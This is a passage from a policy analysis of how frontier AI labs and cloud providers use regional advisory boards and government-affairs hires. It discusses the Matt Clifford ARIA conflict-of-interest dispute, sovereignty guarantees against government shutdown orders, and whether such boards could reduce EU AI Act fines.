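None of these five bodies advises a frontier lab on how to run its model business in a foreign region. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have such a standing board, and their other advisory groups deal with particular subjects. OpenAI has a council of eight experts on mental health and related fields, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI*. It also recruited a group of advisers on its non-profit work, mainly from Californian public life. Anthropic has a council on AI's effects on jobs and economic growth, as Verdict reported.

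The closest equivalent at a lab is the board of directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, with its responsibility for systemic risk.

Cloud companies probably have more boards than AI labs because they sell European control as part of the product. A German ministry comparing AWS with a French cloud provider will ask who runs the servers and which courts have jurisdiction over the provider, while a company comparing Claude with GPT is more likely to ask about quality and price. If more of the labs' customers start asking who can switch a model off, the labs may set up more boards too.

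### Hiring people who know governments

A full-time employee can do much of what an advisory board does. In 2026, Anthropic chose Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its policy work and its relations with governments worldwide. Cuéllar had been a justice of California's Supreme Court and president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation. He had also helped lead California's working group on frontier AI.

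Cuéllar had also served since January 2026 as a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's directors. He stepped down to take the new job, in which he works under the company's management. He now has much more daily influence over what Anthropic tells governments, but less independence from the company.

In April 2026, OpenAI hired Emmanuel Marill from Airbnb as its first managing director for EMEA. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Poaches Airbnb Executive as First EMEA Managing Director* (2026) links the appointment to the company's expansion in a market where political concern about dependence on American AI is growing. Marill works in Paris and reports to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, according to Marketing Edge. Weekly ChatGPT users in the region had grown by 70% in a year, so OpenAI had good commercial reasons to hire a regional head even without political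 pressure.

Other hires bring technical knowledge of a region. Steve Jarrett, chief AI officer of the French telecoms group Orange, agreed to join Anthropic in Paris to adapt its products for European and African markets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic hires Orange’s AI chief as its European build-out accelerates* (2026).

A recent exchange with the British Parliament shows the limits of a regional manager's role. METR, which evaluates AI models, published a redacted report on how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, and a parliamentary committee asked for the full text. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's British and Irish business, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She argued that the redacted details could help other developers move faster, but acknowledged that withholding them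 makes METR's work harder to verify.

The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December and wrote that White's reasoning reinforced concerns that labs put competition before public safety. White had given the committee a prompt and fairly frank answer, but not the document. The European Commission can fine a company for refusing a formal request, which gives a lab a stronger reason to hand over information than good relations do.

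### The dispute over Matt Clifford

Matt Clifford wrote the British government's AI action plan and had been the prime minister's AI adviser. His appointment as Anthropic's managing director of international affairs, in charge of its work with governments outside North America, became public on 2 September 2026. He planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science. According to The Stack, Clifford said that "people everywhere want real agency" over how societies build and use AI, and that Anthropic takes this seriously.

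Officials had known about the job since 31 July. McDonald (2026), the science minister, later told Parliament that they had assessed the conflict of interest and agreed safeguards in August. Clifford would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and could not use what he learned at ARIA to help the company. Anthropic said that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decide on procurement and on spending within programmes (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*).

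Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in her letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), and described Clifford's new post as a global lobbying role. She asked what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic, even by accident, and whether the government thought any conflict was too serious for recusal to solve.

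Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, objected more broadly that Clifford had been the public face of a strategy to build up British AI companies. Those companies would now compete for government contracts against a lobbyist who knew every senior politician and official involved. Darling added that, as chair of ARIA, Clifford could see confidential information about companies that Anthropic might want to buy.

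Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September and announced it the next day, saying he did not want his new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. Stan (2026) notes in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that The Guardian said pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own. He told Darling that nobody had asked him to resign. Both accounts could be true, because public criticism can make a post hard to keep even if no minister asks for a resignation.

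McDonald let him stay under stricter rules until 6 November while the ministry started looking for a successor. During those two months, ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic and had to report to the ministry every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. McDonald expressed confidence in them but ordered a review of how the ministry handles conflicts of interest.

The government's original safeguards were better at keeping a chair out of decisions than at stopping him from using what he knew. A chair can leave the room when colleagues discuss a grant, but he can't forget what he knows about a start-up's finances. A ban on using that information is hard to enforce, since nobody can observe why a lobbyist gives particular advice. Onwurah and Darling had the better argument on this point. They did not show that Clifford had misused anything, and Anthropic's point about spending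 decisions makes it less likely that he could have steered money to his employer.

A long gap between two jobs deals with inside knowledge better than recusal does, because information goes out of date. Clifford had planned to have no gap. Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister, also became an adviser to Anthropic. The *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, from the British watchdog on jobs after public office, noted that he had last seen government information 14 months earlier. The watchdog still found it hard to show that everything he knew was out of date, and gave weight to his assurance that he would not advise on specific British policies.

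### Whether a board could have resisted the June order

The June export-control order took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. A board that meets periodically, like Google Cloud's, would hardly have had time to convene before the company withdrew its models. Its members could have helped explain the shutdown to European customers, but managers who followed advice to disobey the order would have risked prosecution.

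Anthropic's own council was better placed, because its members knew officials in Washington personally. It had existed for more than nine months by then, but it had not prevented the order or the Pentagon's earlier designation of the company as a supply-chain risk. Outsiders can't tell whether relations would have been even worse without it. Retired senators also could not supply the concessions that ended the order, such as a better safeguard and early access to new models.

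Amazon says the AWS European cloud can keep running indefinitely if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and that staff who live in the EU have their own access to a copy of the source code. This could keep a hospital's records available during a break in the network, or perhaps after an order against Amazon's cloud business.

The advisory board would not protect the hospital's access to Claude. If the hospital had been using Fable 5 through the European cloud in June, the board could not have given AWS the right to keep selling the model after Anthropic withdrew it. The board's duty to the European business might not have been a reason to defy the withdrawal either, since that business relies on its American parent for new software.

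Microsoft has made the strongest promise, which is to contest in court any government order to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026) write in *One year on* that the promise is now legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the Commission. Since the promise comes from Microsoft's contracts rather than its European board, a lab could make the same one without appointing anyone.

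A court challenge would have helped little against such a short ban. Anthropic's successful request for a temporary block against the Pentagon took 17 days, and the June controls lasted only 18. Even if Anthropic had sued on the first day and won just as quickly, its customers would have regained access to the models only about a day sooner, and the lawsuit could have harmed the negotiations. A challenge would be far more useful against a year-long ban.

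The promise also has gaps. Microsoft promises to fight an order in court, but not to disobey it while the case is under way. An order to remove one AI model from Microsoft's cloud might not count as an order to stop cloud operations. The research firm Directions on Microsoft (2025) adds that the promise works only if the US government obeys US courts.

Public bodies and highly regulated companies can move to a cloud run by Delos, a German company, if a foreign government legally prevents Microsoft from serving them. This is the most useful protection that either cloud company offers, because it does not depend on winning in court. A ministry could keep using its files and software there and could run an open-weight model, but it could not regain access to a closed model that the developer had withdrawn.

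### Whether a board could reduce an EU fine

A board's warning can prevent a violation, or make it shorter and less serious, if the company acts on it. For example, a European adviser might notice that a lab's public summary of its training data is not detailed enough and persuade the lab to fix it before the Commission writes to the lab about it.

A regional advisory board could justify its cost even if it only slightly reduced the risk of a fine. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance each year of a €100 million fine, and good local advice would cut that chance to 8%. The lab would save an average of €2 million a year, while five advisers paid €100,000 each would cost €500,000. But the lab might get the same advice from a law firm in Brussels, which could examine its documents in detail and would not expect a public role.

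The five existing boards differ a good deal in how much they could help:

- **Partnership on AI's committee** could help most with interpretation, because it discusses how companies should apply the Code of Practice. Any benefit would reach a lab through its own employee on the committee.
- **Google Cloud's board** could pass on complaints from banks or retailers that they lack the information about Gemini they need for their own compliance.
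- **Anthropic's council** has little to offer on European law, since it deals with American and allied security.
- **The AWS and Microsoft boards** oversee data centres, while most of the AI Act's duties for models concern documents, tests and incidents. They could help with cybersecurity if a model with systemic risk ran on their servers, because its provider must protect the hardware as well as the weights.

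The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary could have more influence than any of the advisory boards or political appointees. OpenAI has made the subsidiary responsible for following the Code, so its directors have a clear reason to ask for test results and incident reports. Their influence depends on whether the parent company sends them the information in time and whether they can delay a release in Europe.

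Occasional advisers would probably hear about a serious incident too late to affect the lab's report. A lab that has signed the Code has between 2 and 15 days to report one, while a board might meet only four times a year. Advisers could still improve the lab's reporting procedure in advance. For instance, they could have told OpenAI that Brussels might define a serious incident more broadly than the company did.

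An advisory board can also increase a lab's legal risk. The Commission can fine a provider for intentional or negligent violations. If a board warned in writing that the lab was breaking a rule and the lab did nothing, the Commission could request the minutes and use them as evidence that the lab knew.

### Google's 2019 council

The best-known failure of an AI advisory board happened at Google. Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) and ended it nine days later.

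Google had chosen eight members, including a privacy economist, a mathematician, a philosopher and a former American diplomat (Google, 2019). According to MIT Technology Review, they were to meet four times a year and write reports on the company's AI projects. The subjects would have included facial recognition and biased algorithms.

Critics objected to the council's members rather than its advice. Google employees petitioned against Kay Coles James, who led the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Dyan Gibbens was a sensitive choice because she ran a company that develops autonomous systems for the defence industry, and thousands of employees had already protested against Google's work on military drone images. Time reported that one invitee declined within a week. Google concluded that the council could not work as intended "in the current environment" and promised to seek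 outside opinions in other ways.

Bryson (2019), a computer scientist on the council, thought that Google had lost something valuable, because the members knew things the company did not and were likely to say exactly what they thought. She also thought they were willing to listen and change their minds. The council ended too soon to show whether she was right.

Google had tried to include people with opposing political views, and its own staff would not accept the result. The retired banking and retail executives on its 2025 cloud board are unlikely to provoke a petition, but they may also be less likely to challenge the company about a military contract or a dangerous model. A company that wants blunt criticism from its advisers probably has to accept some public argument about whom it appoints.

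Schuett and colleagues cite several failures as evidence that boards are hard to design. Their paper is a guide to the choices a company faces, but it doesn't measure how often boards change companies' decisions. A lab can use it to avoid obvious mistakes, such as leaving a board's responsibilities unclear, but not to predict how much a new board will reduce its risks.

### Advice or lobbying

Supporters of regional boards can cite local knowledge, early warning and trust as benefits. Local knowledge is the strongest argument. An executive who has run a German company will know, as an engineer in California may not, that a works council, which represents employees, can have a say in whether a company introduces monitoring software. How much early warning a board gives depends on what its members see. The benefit for trust is hard to measure, and many German companies buy American cloud services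 even though few prefer them.

Critics see boards as a way to sell products or improve a company's image. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government* described the Anthropic council as a means of securing the company's place in the American security market. Anthropic's announcement supports that reading, since it lists the company's $200 million Pentagon agreement and other government work alongside the new members. Reuters noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced a similar council.

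The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to fix its image problem with a new nonprofit advisory board* charged that OpenAI appointed advisers on its non-profit work for public relations, while the company faced criticism for becoming more commercial. Google's descriptions of its own boards invite the same suspicion. It called its board for the American public sector an "important feedback channel" that would help "drive differentiation" in the market, according to Government Technology, and used very similar language about its European board.

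Stéphane Ducable, a member of the AWS board, also leads the team that deals with policymakers across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. His knowledge of European governments is useful, but his dual role is a problem because the board is supposed to hold the European cloud to account, and part of his regular job is to present AWS's case to those governments.

Advisers often lobby a government and gather useful advice for their company in the same conversation. When Clifford meets a minister in Seoul or Berlin, he can argue for Anthropic's preferred rules and also learn which of its plans the government will not accept. The meeting helps the public only if what he learns changes what the company does. A lab could show that advice changes its decisions by publishing its advisers' recommendations once a year, with trade secrets removed, and saying which ones it rejected. The announcements of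 the Google, Anthropic and AWS boards do not mention such a plan.
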